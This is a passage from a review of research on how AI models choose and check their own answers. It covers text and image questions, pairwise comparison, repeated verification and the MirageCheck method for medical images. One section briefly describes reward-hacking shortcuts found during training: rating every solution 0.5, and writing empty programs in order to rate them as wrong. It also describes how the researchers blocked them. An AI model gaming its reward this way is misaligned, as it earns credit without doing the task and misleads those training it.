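They describe the effect as particularly evident on GeoQA, where the average gain was 0.9 points. VLAA-Thinker-3B accounted for nearly all of that, gaining 4.1 points with four candidates and 4.5 with eight. It was one of the models that tended to solve the question again, so its gain may have little to do with judging.

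The results do support the narrower conclusion that seeing the image made surprisingly little difference. If the models had compared each candidate with the diagram, removing the diagram should have lowered accuracy in most comparisons. VLAA-Thinker-7B did lose 7.3 and 4.3 points on MathVista, but R1-VL-7B gained 4.5 and 2.5 on the same test. Perhaps the candidates already describe the image, so a judge can compare their descriptions without seeing it. The models may also have used the image but misread it as badly as before. The accuracy figures alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

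The study also used GPT-4o-mini to flag "aha moments", points in a chain of thought where the model being tested stops, goes back or checks an earlier step. Answers containing these moments were no more accurate than others, and the moments seldom turned a wrong answer into a right one. The accuracy comparison is weaker evidence against rechecking than it looks, because a model may recheck more often on hard questions. Equal accuracy on harder questions would then suggest that rechecking helps. The low rate of successful corrections doesn't have this problem.

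*Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, by Shi, Yang and colleagues, tests the same behaviour more directly. After a model has reasoned about an image, the researchers swap the image for a similar-looking one with a different meaning and test whether the model detects the change. They built 800 such image pairs, partly from MathVista, and call the model's apparent second look at the image an illusion.

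### The gap on competition mathematics

Doubts about self-selection began with text. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, built a framework to compare how well a model generates answers with how well it discriminates among answers it has already generated. Across several open and commercial language models, discrimination was not reliably better than generation, which challenged the idea that a model could improve its output through its own judgement alone. Those models are now old, but newer ones still miss many of their own correct answers.

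In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain measured this on 86 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a text-only test. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so lucky guesses inflate coverage far less than on a multiple-choice test.

GPT-5.4-mini had a correct answer among its eight samples on 47 problems (54.7 percent) and selected a correct answer on 36 of those (41.9 percent of all problems). Jain reports that this recovered 36 percent of the headroom between single-sample accuracy and the 54.7 percent ceiling, which implies a single-sample accuracy of about 35 percent. The second model, Gemini-3.5-flash, recovered 43 percent of its headroom.

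Both models recovered a much larger share than the 14 percent that Qwen3.5-27B recovered on Video-Holmes. The two tests differ in many ways besides text versus video, including how much of the headroom comes from lucky guesses, so this comparison doesn't show that text is easier to verify.

Voting didn't close the gap on the AIME problems, where the samples gave many different answers. Voting normally works better when the wrong answers differ from one another, but eight samples may be too few for this to help. If one sample is correct and the other seven each give a different wrong answer, every answer gets one vote.

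Jain found a larger selection gap for the stronger generator and concluded that the gap widens with capability. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and a larger gap doesn't have to mean worse selection. If two models each recover 40 percent of their headroom, they select equally well, but the one with 20 points of headroom has a gap of 12 points and the one with 30 has a gap of 18.

Tracking models through training gives better evidence that generation and verification can develop separately. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, found that training a model to generate better answers on a task did not make it correspondingly better at verifying its own answers.

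Jain also tried verifiers from a different model family. On 86 problems, a stronger verifier picked three more correct answers than the model itself did (a gain of 3.5 points), and a weaker one picked two fewer (a loss of 2.3 points). Jain describes the gap as "a structural ceiling on same-model self-improvement". But the size of the gap depends on how the model selects, and two changes to the procedure have made the same models much better at picking from their own samples.

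### Comparing candidates in pairs

A model can score candidates two at a time instead of scoring each one alone. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared this with pointwise scoring, using a scale from 1 to 10 for both. Its main tests covered four text-only models on programming and competition mathematics.

Pointwise scoring gave too many candidates top marks. In one programming problem, Qwen3-4B-Instruct gave 12 of the 16 solutions 10 out of 10, though only 4 were correct. It then picked one that passed the examples but was too slow for large inputs. In another problem, the only correct solution scored 8 and an incorrect one scored 10. Pairwise comparison picked a correct solution for both problems.

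Singh and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a common scale. A model that sees one solution at a time has nothing to compare it with, so two scores of 8 may not mean the same thing. When it sees two together, it only has to decide which is better. Singh and colleagues also cite a bias towards approving wrong solutions. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) found this bias when models judged their own answers one at a time.

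Comparing every pair of 16 candidates would take 120 comparisons, so the system runs fewer, using a method modelled on a Swiss chess tournament. It first compares random pairs so that every candidate takes part, then adds comparisons until each candidate has had a minimum number. Next, it sorts the candidates by their results so far and compares neighbours that haven't yet been compared. Comparisons between near equals are the most informative, since the result for an uneven pair is easy to predict.

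In each comparison, the model rates both solutions. The weight of the result is the difference between the ratings divided by 9, with a small minimum so that close results still count. A candidate's score is its weighted share of wins. For example, if a candidate wins one comparison by 9 to 2 and loses another by 5 to 6, the win has weight 7/9 and the loss 1/9, so the score is 7/8, or 0.875. Counting wins without weights would give 0.5. This method assumes that the model's two ratings differ more when it picks the better solution, which is a weaker version of the assumption behind pointwise scores.

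With 16 candidates, pairwise comparison consistently beat pointwise scoring. On CodeContests, a set of 165 programming problems, accuracy rose from 66.1 to 73.3 percent for GPT-OSS-20B and from 39.4 to 46.1 percent for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The gains on the HMMT mathematics contest were 10.0 and 6.7 points, but the set is so small that these amount to three and two problems.

The method also worked on real software issues. Gemini-2.5-Flash generated eight patches for each of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite. Taking the first patch resolved 26.3 percent of the issues, pointwise scoring resolved 28.3 percent, and pairwise comparison resolved 33.3 percent. The model had only the issue description and the patches, and it couldn't run code.

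Part of the pairwise method's advantage could come from extra computation, since it made up to 48 comparisons for 16 candidates. Singh and colleagues therefore also compared the methods at 64 calls each. Averaged over the programming tests, Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached about 45 percent with pairwise comparisons and 33 percent with pointwise scores. The pointwise method used its calls on 32 candidates, scoring each once. Scoring 16 candidates three times each would have been a closer comparison, because averaging can separate candidates that tie on a single score.

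On one set of 131 programming problems, comparing samples in pairs mattered more than how the pairs were chosen. The tournament reached 76.3 percent and random pairing 72.5, a difference of five problems. The gain over a single sample was largest on the hardest problems, where accuracy rose from 40.2 to 63.9 percent. On easy problems, a single sample was already right 99.3 percent of the time.

The main comparisons are with pointwise scoring and single samples, not with majority voting. This is reasonable for programs, because a vote can't count two differently written solutions as the same answer. For the mathematics contests, these comparisons don't show whether the model's judgement beats a plain count of answers, which Wu and colleagues' models failed to do.

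Singh and colleagues also tested recursive self-aggregation, an alternative to picking. The model reads a few candidates, writes a new answer that combines them, and repeats this over several rounds. Single-sample accuracy can rise, but in their tests coverage fell with every round, because the model often discarded a correct answer that disagreed with the rest. On the same 131 programming problems, picking by pairs with 48 comparisons beat the best accuracy that aggregation reached. Picking can also be used within aggregation. On AIME 2025, aggregation that kept only the eight best candidates after every second round reached 93.3 percent, with less computing time than aggregation alone needed for similar accuracy.

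### Checking each candidate many times

The other change is to check each candidate repeatedly. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, generate 200 candidates for each question. The model then judged each candidate correct or incorrect many times, and the candidate's score was the average of those verdicts. If other candidates scored within 0.05 of the top one, the model compared each pair in this group, including the top candidate, several times. The system returned the candidate that won the most pairings.

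| Test | Problems | Solved with one sample | Vote over 200 | Vote over 1,000 | Self-verification over 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| MATH | 500 | 426 | 460 | 460 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math | 200 | 104 | 118 | 120 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning | 140 | 63 | 75 | 73 | 97 |

Self-verification beat the vote on all four tests, by 22 problems on LiveBench Reasoning but by only 7 of 500 on MATH. The figures come from single runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The vote also used less computation, but more would not have helped it much, since it did no better on AIME with 10,000 samples than with 50.

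One AIME problem shows what the repeated checks add. The task is to count the triples of whole numbers that satisfy two equations, and the correct answer is 601. Only 1 of the 200 candidates reached it, while 124 gave the answer 1. By the accept-or-reject formula, a single check would be nearly useless here. For half of the accepted answers to be correct, even a verifier with t = 0.9 could approve only about one in 220 wrong candidates.

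Averaging many checks can work better than using one because the average ranks candidates instead of only passing or failing them. The correct solution scored 0.98, the best-scoring wrong answer, 6, scored 0.76, and the most common answer scored at most 0.36. A candidate with a true acceptance rate of 0.76 passes about three out of four single checks, so one check often doesn't distinguish it from the correct solution. With 50 checks, the chance error in its average score is typically about 0.06, much less than the 0.22 difference between the top two scores.

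Repeated checking removes only this random error. As with voting, the average converges on the model's usual judgment, so a wrong candidate it approves 99 percent of the time will still rank above a correct one it approves 98 percent of the time. Repeated checking also takes a lot of compute, since checking 200 candidates 50 times each means 10,000 checks for one question.

Zhao and colleagues found that selection became more accurate as they added candidates, with the number of checks per candidate held fixed. They had expected it to get harder, since there are more wrong answers to reject. They tested only questions that had at least one correct candidate and that a vote did not already get right. They attribute the improvement to a larger pool being more likely to contain a correct solution that is also clearly written and complete, which makes it easier to verify.

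A larger pool also contains more convincing wrong solutions, so the effect depends on whether the best correct solution scores above the best wrong one. Two of the five VLMs in Wu and colleagues' study got worse at selection on both tests when given more candidates, although the models made a single choice from a list, without repeated checks.

Zhao and colleagues also found two ways to make each check more accurate. One is to have the model compare a candidate with others, because the places where two solutions differ suggest where an error might be. Language models often miss an error when they search a whole solution, but can recognise it once they know where to look. The other is to rewrite a candidate as a formal proof, with separate statements and justifications, before checking it, because a chain of thought helps a model find an answer but is harder to verify. Without such help, the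 leading models of the time were poor at verification.

These experiments all use text. Disagreement between candidates could be just as useful on image questions. If one candidate counts three baseball players and another counts four, the model can recount the players. But it still has to see the fourth figure correctly, and a clearer written argument won't help with that. Pairwise comparison would also help little if both candidates misread the image in the same way.

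### Training a model to judge while it learns to generate

Singh and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to compare its own solutions, using about 24,000 programming problems with automatic tests. At each step, the model wrote several solutions to a problem, and the tests showed which were correct. It then rated pairs of those solutions, and the training rewarded both correct programs and accurate ratings.

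The system converts each rating to a value v between 0 and 1, and sets y to 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one. The reward for a rating is 1 − |v − y| if v is within 0.2 of y and 0 otherwise, and the reward for the pair is the average of the two. If the model gives 0.9 to a correct solution and 0.1 to an incorrect one, the reward for the pair is 0.9. If it gives the incorrect one 0.5 instead, the reward is 0.45.

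Without the cut-off at 0.2, a model could always earn half of the maximum reward by giving every solution 0.5, without learning to tell solutions apart. Another shortcut appeared when training included pairs of two incorrect solutions. The model could write empty programs and earn reward by correctly rating them as wrong. Singh and colleagues prevented this by using only pairs with at least one correct solution.

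With 16 candidate solutions, a model trained on pairs of solutions reached 53.9 percent on LiveCodeBench-v5, a set of 279 programming problems. A model trained in the same way to score one solution at a time reached 47.4 percent. The differences on two other programming tests were 6.8 and 7.3 points.

Learning to judge also improved generation. The model trained on pairs had higher single-sample accuracy than a model trained only to write programs, by 2.9, 2.7 and 8.7 points on the three tests. It wrote only half as many solutions per problem during training, because the rest of its budget went to judging. Chen and colleagues likewise found that learning to self-verify improved reasoning, although better generation did not improve self-verification.

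The model has to train on its own current solutions to get the full benefit. When Singh and colleagues instead used a fixed set of solutions that the model had written before training, accuracy was lower on every test. A model's mistakes change as it improves, so the old solutions no longer resembled the ones it had to judge. The method also requires checking which solutions are correct throughout training. Programs come with tests that do this automatically, but for most questions about images someone has to supply the answer first.

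## Why checking an answer against an image fails

Checking helps most when it uses a different operation from the one that produced the answer. Solving x³ + 2x = 33 takes algebra or trial and error, but checking the answer 3 takes one substitution, which a mistake in the algebra can't affect. Most claims about an image can't be checked by substitution. To check that a photograph shows four baseball players, a VLM has to find the players again, using the same encoder and weights it used for the first count.

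When a model checks its answer by reading the image again, the value of the check depends mostly on how often the second reading repeats the mistakes of the first. Suppose the model accepts its answer if the two readings agree, which happens for 95 percent of correct readings and 80 percent of misreadings. By the accept-or-reject formula, an acceptance then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. If only 10 percent of misreadings recurred, it would multiply them by 9.5.

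### A count, a side and an object

Some steps in answering a question about an image don't require looking at it, and those steps are easier to check. Counting, for example, means finding the objects and then adding them up. In *From Seeing to Reporting*, Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) separated these two steps by having models list every shape in an image, with its position, and then state the totals. Each of the 50 test images contained 121 to 200 shapes. On average, the length of GPT-6.1's list differed from the true total by 0.04 shapes, but the total it stated in the same response was off by 7.8. Having a program count the list entries instead cut the error in the counts for each type of shape by 84 percent.

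A program that counts the entries in a model's list doesn't repeat the model's mistakes in adding up, but it can't find an object that is missing from the list. On aerial photographs and document pages, GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 listed only 68 to 88 percent of the objects, and counting the entries reduced the error by 20 percent at most. The program also can't correct a wrong entry, so if a model lists a bystander as a fourth baseball player, the program will count four players.

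A left-right judgement has a smaller non-visual part. The model has to locate an object and then compare its position with a reference point, such as the middle of the image. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verification Mirage* on 40 medical images, each with one annotated region. Five VLMs judged statements that placed the region's centre to the left or right of the middle of the image, or above or below it. Without help, 55 percent of their verdicts were correct, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing. Accuracy rose to 60 percent when the prompt included the coordinate that settled the question. It was 53 percent when the prompt included the other coordinate, such as the centre's vertical position in a left-right question.

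With the relevant coordinate, the task is only to compare a number with one half, so 60 percent is a poor score. Failure to locate the region can't explain the remaining errors. These small models often had the fact they needed and still gave the wrong verdict.

A yes-or-no question about one object requires no adding or comparing. *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* reports that such questions cut the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with an invented object from 49 to 36 percent. But the researchers asked only about objects they already knew were invented, so a model that answered "No" to every question would have cut the share to zero. The result therefore doesn't show how many real objects LLaVA-1.5 would also have denied.

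The results were less favorable on the study's other measure, where invented objects fell from 14.3 to 9.3 percent of all objects mentioned. That means about four in ten invented objects were removed, so the model confirmed about six in ten of them even when asked directly.

### Six models checking medical answers

In their main experiment, Jin and colleagues tested how well six small open VLMs, three of them specialised in medicine, could check their own answers. The models answered many kinds of question from five datasets about medical images such as X-rays, scans and pathology slides. Each model then received the image, the question and its own answer in a fresh context, and judged whether the answer was correct. A language model labelled each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer, and a human expert agreed with 98 of 100 sampled labels.

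On average, the models accepted 71.0 percent of their wrong answers. The rate ranged from 46 percent for Phi-4-Multimodal to 92 percent for HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B. Overall, 48.5 percent of the verdicts were wrong. The model accepted wrong answers at a higher rate than it rejected correct ones in 27 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset.

The models also accepted about 81 percent of their correct answers, so the odds that an accepted answer was correct were only 0.81/0.71, or 1.15, times the odds before checking. If 41 percent of the initial answers are correct, as in a later experiment in the same study, about 44.5 percent of the accepted answers are correct.

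### Why a model accepts its own errors

A lenient verifier would accept many wrong answers regardless of which model wrote them. To test whether authorship matters, Jin and colleagues had each of the six models judge the same 20,394 wrong answers, drawn from all six, without revealing the source. This produced 122,364 judgements. Their statistical analysis controlled for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each model's errors were.

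All six verifiers accepted their own errors more readily than other models' errors. The odds of acceptance ranged from 2.32 times as high for Lingshu-7B to 8.53 times as high for MedGemma-1.5-4B. A verifier that accepts half of the comparable errors from other models would accept about 70 percent of its own at the lower ratio and about 90 percent at the higher one.

One possible explanation is that models favour their own answers, whether right or wrong, perhaps because of the wording. Jin and colleagues tested this with 1,200 answers, half of them correct. The verifiers accepted their own correct answers about 10.5 points more often than other models' correct answers, and their own wrong answers about 17.6 points more often than other models' wrong answers. The average difference of 7.1 points suggests that part of the effect is specific to errors, but the difference ranged from −7 points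 for Phi-4-Multimodal to +26 for Gemma-4-E4B. Without Gemma, the average would be 3.3 points.

The models' preference for their own correct answers may not come from style either. A model that reads an image the same way twice will agree with itself whether the reading is right or wrong. Shared misreadings and a preference for familiar wording would both produce the high odds ratios, and the experiment can't fully separate them. In either case, the verifier is most likely to approve the errors that a system using its verdicts most needs to catch.

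### Changing the image, hiding the answer

If a model reaches its verdict by comparing the answer with the image, a different image should often change the verdict. Jin and colleagues replaced each image with the most similar other image from the same dataset and question type, then repeated the check. Of the answers a model had accepted with the original image, it still accepted 66.4 percent of the wrong ones and 70.4 percent of the correct ones.

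About a third of the verdicts changed when the image was swapped for the most similar one, so the models did use the image. But the swap removed wrong and correct acceptances at nearly the same rate. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that withholding the image made surprisingly little difference to which candidate a VLM chose. The test is imperfect because the most similar image may show the same condition, in which case the old answer may still be right. On PMC-VQA, only 35 percent of wrong acceptances and 38 percent of correct ones remained after the swap. Verdicts there depended much more on the image, but the models were still only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

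The models may have used the image but focused on the wrong part of it. In one of the datasets, annotators had drawn boxes around the relevant regions, and the researchers used these to direct the verifier. Marking the box on the image lowered acceptance by 7.6 points for wrong answers and 6.4 points for correct ones. Cropping the image to the box lowered acceptance more for correct answers (23.8 points) than for wrong ones (13.7 points). With only 194 cases from 42 images, these results don't rule out a modest benefit, but they show no sign of a large one.

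The proposed answer might also sway the verifier. Someone who has just read "left lung" may more easily see something there. To remove this influence, Jin and colleagues had the model answer the question again without seeing its first answer. When the first answer was wrong, the second was the same as the first or compatible with it 79.0 percent of the time. In a separate sample of 1,503 wrong answers, only 8.3 percent of second attempts were correct.

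Some of this repetition may come from greedy decoding rather than from a firm misreading of the image, but answering again is a poor check either way. When an answer was accepted if the model's second answer agreed with it, the models accepted about 90 percent of wrong answers, compared with 71 percent when they could see the answer they were judging. Seeing the answer therefore isn't the main problem, and it may even help by giving the model something specific to check.

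### Five rounds of feedback

False acceptance matters more when a system acts on the verdict. Jin and colleagues built a loop in which a model answers a question, checks the answer, and answers again after receiving the verdict and its explanation. After five turns, 66.9 to 96.0 percent of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and the verifier had approved them. Only 1.5 to 5.9 percent had become correct.

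Average accuracy fell from 41.2 to 38.6 percent, so the loop introduced more errors than it corrected. The prompt may be partly responsible. The published template requires the model to "provide a corrected answer" whatever the verdict, which could lead it to change an answer that the verifier had rightly approved. But this instruction can't explain the false approvals, because the verifier doesn't see it.

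### Turning the answer into a measurement

Jin and colleagues' fix, MirageCheck, replaces the general question "Is this answer correct?" with a narrow one about what the image shows. It uses the same model for every step, each in a fresh context, and re-examines only answers that the ordinary check has accepted.

Suppose a model is asked which kidney has a cyst and answers "the left". In the Contrast step, the model answers again without seeing its first answer, and this time it says "the right". It then sees both answers but not the scan, and writes a neutral question to distinguish between them, such as "On which side of the image is the cyst?"

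In the Measure step, the model gets the scan and this question, but neither answer. It records that the cyst is on the right side of the image. The system locks this observation before the next step, so the model can't change it to suit an answer.

In the Bind step, the model gets the observation and the two answers in random order, but it isn't shown the scan or told which answer came first. It picks the answer that the observation supports. Scans of this kind usually show the patient's left side on the right of the image, so the model should pick "the left". If it does, the acceptance stands; otherwise, the system withdraws it. The system uses the second answer only to identify what to measure, never as a vote.

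The table compares MirageCheck with three other checks, with results averaged over the six models and five datasets. Self-grounded verification has the model describe the image before it receives the proposed answer. The last two columns are calculated from the published averages.

| Check | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Correct answers accepted (%) | Effect of acceptance on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
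| Ordinary check | 71.0 | 81.4 | × 1.15 |
| Answer again and compare | 89.9 | 94.4 | × 1.05 |
| Self-grounded verification | 59.4 | 73.9 | × 1.25 |
| MirageCheck | 44.8 | 64.5 | × 1.44 |

MirageCheck's rate of accepting wrong answers was 14.6 percentage points lower than that of self-grounded verification, the best alternative. (The paper's breakdown by dataset gives a lower average for MirageCheck, 39.5 percent, which doesn't match its breakdown by model.) Two methods that increase the image's influence on the model's output separated correct answers from wrong ones no better than the ordinary check did.

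MirageCheck rejects 37 percent of the wrong answers that the ordinary check accepts, but it also rejects about 21 percent of the correct ones. A preliminary version of the test rejected 2,809 of the wrong answers (23.9 percent) and 1,064 of the correct ones (12.1 percent). If a system has only one candidate answer for each question, every correct answer rejected leads to an unnecessary retry or a refusal.

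Two comparisons suggest that MirageCheck does more than reject more answers or use more computation. On PMC-VQA, it raised balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on correct answers and accuracy on wrong ones) from 56.4 to 64.2 percent, while withdrawing the same number of acceptances at random lowered it to 55.3 percent. Because MirageCheck needs about nine model calls per answer, Jin and colleagues also compared it with a majority vote over nine ordinary checks. Where both methods returned a verdict, the vote accepted 76 percent of wrong answers and MirageCheck accepted 56 percent.

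Each step also seems to matter. On a subset of PathVQA, the full method accepted 53 percent of wrong answers, compared with 72 percent without Contrast and 69 percent without Measure. Letting the model see the two competing answers while it measured raised the rate by 3 points, so hiding them helps a little.

Even with these gains, an acceptance from MirageCheck is weak evidence. If 41 percent of all answers are correct, about half of the answers it accepts are correct. Replacing the ordinary check with MirageCheck stopped the five-turn loop from lowering accuracy but didn't improve it, since final accuracy was 41.3 percent, almost exactly where it started. Nearly a third of the average difference in final accuracy between the two checks came from one pairing of model and dataset, Qwen3-VL-8B on VQA-RAD, where final accuracy was 59.5 percent with MirageCheck and 34.0 percent with the ordinary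 check.

### Beyond medicine and small models

The 71.0 percent figure probably overstates the problem for everyday images. Jin and colleagues compared samples from two medical and two general benchmarks, and all five VLMs they tested accepted wrong answers more often on the medical ones, by 22 to 34 percentage points. Medical questions often depend on small visual differences that these models detect poorly, and a model that can't detect a difference when answering won't detect it when checking. The benchmarks also differ in difficulty and question format, so subject matter may not account for the whole gap.

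Another limit is that all six models are small, and a stronger model may look at an image more carefully the second time. Still, the central finding, that misreadings recur, also holds for some much larger models. Shi and colleagues gave GPT-6.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash screenshots with an instruction and asked where to click. When a model clicked in the wrong place, a second call to the same model clicked in nearly the same place 83 percent of the time for GPT-6.1, 64 percent for Sonnet and 73 percent for Gemini.

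These models make far fewer errors to begin with. GPT-6.1 missed only 23 of the 260 targets and repeated 19 of those errors, which gives its 83 percent. A better model can therefore be right much more often and still be poor at detecting its own errors.

### When recognising is easier than producing

The difficulty affects only certain kinds of checking. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three kinds of generation-verification gap. The cubic equation is an example of a computational gap. A factual gap exists when a model can recognise a fact it can't recall. An aesthetic gap exists when a model can tell that one piece of work is better than another but can't produce work of that quality.

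The researchers studied factual gaps by teaching eight open text models from four families invented facts, such as that "Hoibalbali" cures a disease called "Blue Striped Axzazari". The training texts stated each fact in ten ways but never included test questions. After each round of training, the researchers tested whether each model could supply the fact, confirm it, and reject a false version.

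In every family, the models learned to verify the facts before they could produce them. For part of the training, verification was well above chance while generation was near zero. Further training on unrelated facts also damaged generation more than verification. Larger models show a similar gap on real facts. For basketball scores from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50 percent of the time, but accepted the right score 80 percent of the time and rejected a wrong one 88 percent.

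Recognition can fail after a fact is updated. When the researchers replaced a fact with a new version and trained the models on it, the models began to produce the new answer but confirmed both the new and old answers, even though the two can't both be true.

A question about an image can also involve a factual gap. Identifying a bird from a photograph requires seeing its markings and recalling the name of the species. Proposing a name helps the model recall it but not see the markings. The model might therefore confirm a species that it would not have named. Davidson and colleagues tested only text, so how much this would help a VLM is unknown. Proposing a number doesn't help a model count players in this way, because the model already knows the word "three".

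Lu and colleagues found similar differences between tasks in a study of 37 text-only models on nine benchmarks. Checking helped more with Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics than with questions that test knowledge or with matrix multiplication, where checking the product mostly means computing it again. Checking a count of the players in a photograph also means counting them again, so it is more like matrix multiplication than Sudoku.

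### When a different model helps

If a model's misreadings recur, another model with different misreadings might catch them. Lu and colleagues measured this with verifier gain, the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. By this measure, the ordinary check in the medical study gained about 3 points. Lu and colleagues also confirmed, with up to ten attempts per problem, that verifier gain predicts how much a system improves by sampling until the verifier accepts an answer.

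Models gained least from checking their own answers, slightly more from checking answers by other models in their family, and most from checking answers by models from other families. To test whether similar solutions explained this, Lu and colleagues used a separate language model to turn each solution into a list of numbers, then measured how close two models' lists were. Across 108 pairs of models from different families, the verifier accepted more wrong answers and the gain was smaller when the two models' solutions were more similar.

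Training for reasoning widened the difference by making models more likely to accept their own wrong answers but better at checking other families' work. One possible reason is that these models already check their work as they write, so any error left in the final answer has already passed one check by the same model. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 percent of the Qwen3 models' solutions and 73 percent of the DeepSeek models', but in only 1 to 2 percent of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

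Coming from a different model family isn't enough to make a model a good verifier. The averages across families include strong models checking much weaker ones, where some of the gain may come from the verifier being better at the task. In Jain's experiment on competition mathematics, a weaker verifier from another family was worse at choosing answers than the model itself. In *When to Rethink*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that strength matters for images too. Two Qwen2.5-VL models answered questions about photographs, science diagrams and tables, and InternVL3 models with 2 to 38 billion parameters judged their answers. When a judge rejected an answer, the Qwen model tried again. Accuracy improved with every judge, and larger judges generally helped more.

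The click experiment more directly compares checking with the same model and checking with a different one. When GPT-6.1 clicked in the wrong place, a second call of GPT-6.1 chose nearly the same place 83 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Disagreement with Gemini therefore flagged 14 of GPT-6.1's 23 errors, while disagreement between the two GPT-6.1 calls flagged only 4.

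Gemini also disagreed with many more of the correct clicks. Checking with Gemini flagged 14 percent of all clicks, compared with 4 percent for a second call of GPT-6.1. When Shi and colleagues adjusted both checks to flag about 7 percent of clicks, Gemini caught 9 of the 23 errors and the second GPT-6.1 call caught 6. Gemini's advantage was then much smaller, and with so few errors it could be due to chance.

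VLMs from different companies may also make similar errors. In *Hidden Clones*, the correlation between two models' errors on questions about photographs was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. By one measure, the 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) gives examples in which three independently trained VLMs gave the same confident wrong answer while making little use of the image. Similar training data could cause this, as could images that are hard to read.

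Using a different judge from the same model family does little to prevent bias towards familiar outputs. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that every multimodal model it tested tended to favour its own outputs. Among models based on Qwen, the judge also favoured the other model's outputs in 9 of the 12 pairings.

All three models miss some of the same objects. A single call to either of the other two models found at most 9 percent of the items that GPT-6.1 missed in all three attempts on shop shelves, aerial photographs and crowded scenes of similar objects. On document pages, a call found 18 to 26 percent of such items. GPT-6.1 found the most objects of the three models, which again suggests that adding a weaker model to a stronger one helps little.

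### What a useful check needs

A check adds information only if it is likely to come out differently when the answer is wrong. With an image, the most direct way to do this is to show the model detail that was missing on its first attempt. Systems often shrink large screenshots before a model sees them, which can make small text and icons unreadable. Shi and colleagues had each model click once, then look at a full-resolution crop around that point and click again. The share of clicks that hit the target rose from 64.5 to 87.5 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 78 to 87 percent for Sonnet 5.5. The rise for GPT-6.1, from 88.5 to 90 percent, could be chance.

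Cropping didn't help the small models with medical images, so a lack of detail isn't always the problem. If a model can't tell a cyst from normal tissue, enlarging the image won't help. Cropping can also remove context that the answer depends on, such as the rest of the body in a question about left and right.

A checking question also has to distinguish the proposed answer from a likely alternative, and asking more questions isn't enough. When Zhu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-3B write and answer its own checking questions before giving a verdict, its accuracy on table questions was 53.7 percent with one extra question, 52.1 with two and 51.4 with three. Its accuracy on photographs and science questions also fell with each added question. In MirageCheck, the model also writes its own question, but bases it on a disagreement between two answers and answers it without seeing either of them.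 The two studies used different models and data, so they don't prove that this explains the different results, but the ablation without Contrast also suggests it does.

Finally, the verdict has to follow from the result of the check. The coordinate test showed that small models can have the deciding fact and fail to use it. In such cases, a fixed rule or a short program is safer than another judgement by the model. When the model gives the verdict, the wording of the check also matters. Across five wordings of a direct yes-or-no check, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy on photographs ranged from 47.2 to 52.4 percent, and no wording was best on all three types of question.

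For the photograph of baseball players, this kind of check would start from the disagreement between "three" and "four" and find the figure that only one count includes. The model would then be given an enlarged crop of that figure, without either count, and describe the person's clothes. A rule set in advance would treat a uniform as support for four and ordinary clothes as support for three. This is a much simpler task than recounting the whole scene, but the check still fails if the model mistakes a bystander's jacket for a uniform in the crop too.

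## Choosing by confidence, attention to the image or stability

A model that checks its own answer against an image often repeats its first mistake. Some selection methods therefore rank candidates without asking the model to judge them. They use signals the model produces while writing each candidate, such as its confidence or its attention to the image, or they test whether the answer stays the same when the image changes slightly. These signals come from inside the model or from new samples, unlike the style of the reasoning, which Tong and colleagues found useless for selection.

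### Confidence

The simplest measure of confidence is the average log-probability of the tokens that the model chose. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, instead use the probabilities of all possible next tokens and measure how far they are from uniform:

self-certainty at one step = −(1/V) × Σ log(V × p(j))

Here V is the size of the vocabulary and p(j) is the probability of token j. A candidate's score is the average over all its tokens. With a vocabulary of four tokens, equal probabilities of 0.25 give a self-certainty of 0. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.43, and probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.08.

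Self-certainty takes almost no computation, and it can rank programs and other outputs that can't be tallied in a vote. Where voting is possible, it works better than self-certainty. Kang and colleagues tested a text-only Llama model on mathematics and on predicting the output of programs. Average accuracy was 47.9 percent with the first usable answer, 52.7 percent with the most confident candidate and 56.2 percent with a majority vote.

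Confidence mostly measures how predictable the text is, and a wrong answer can be very predictable. In *Reasoning or Fluency?*, Kim and Kim (2026) computed confidence scores for text-only reasoning with the earlier steps hidden from the model, and again with the steps shuffled. Selection accuracy changed little in most of their tests, so the scores can't have depended much on whether one step followed from another.

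A VLM's confidence can also be insensitive to the image. *LookBack* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) scored 25 candidates per question with the image and again without it. Self-certainty ranked the same candidate first both times in 36 to 64 percent of cases, depending on the model and task, whereas two random picks would match in 4 percent. The top candidate still changed in at least a third of cases, so the paper's conclusion that removing the image barely changes the selection is too strong.

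Their second test is more convincing. They kept LLaVA-1.5-7B's candidate responses fixed but scored them with a random image in place of the right one. Choosing by self-certainty kept about half of its advantage over choosing at random on questions about photographs, and all of it on image descriptions. Much of that advantage therefore did not depend on what the image showed.

### Attention to the image

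When a VLM produces a token, each attention head in each layer gives a weight to every earlier token, including the tokens that encode the image. Each head's weights add up to 1. The image-attention share is the total weight a head gives to image tokens, averaged over all heads and layers.

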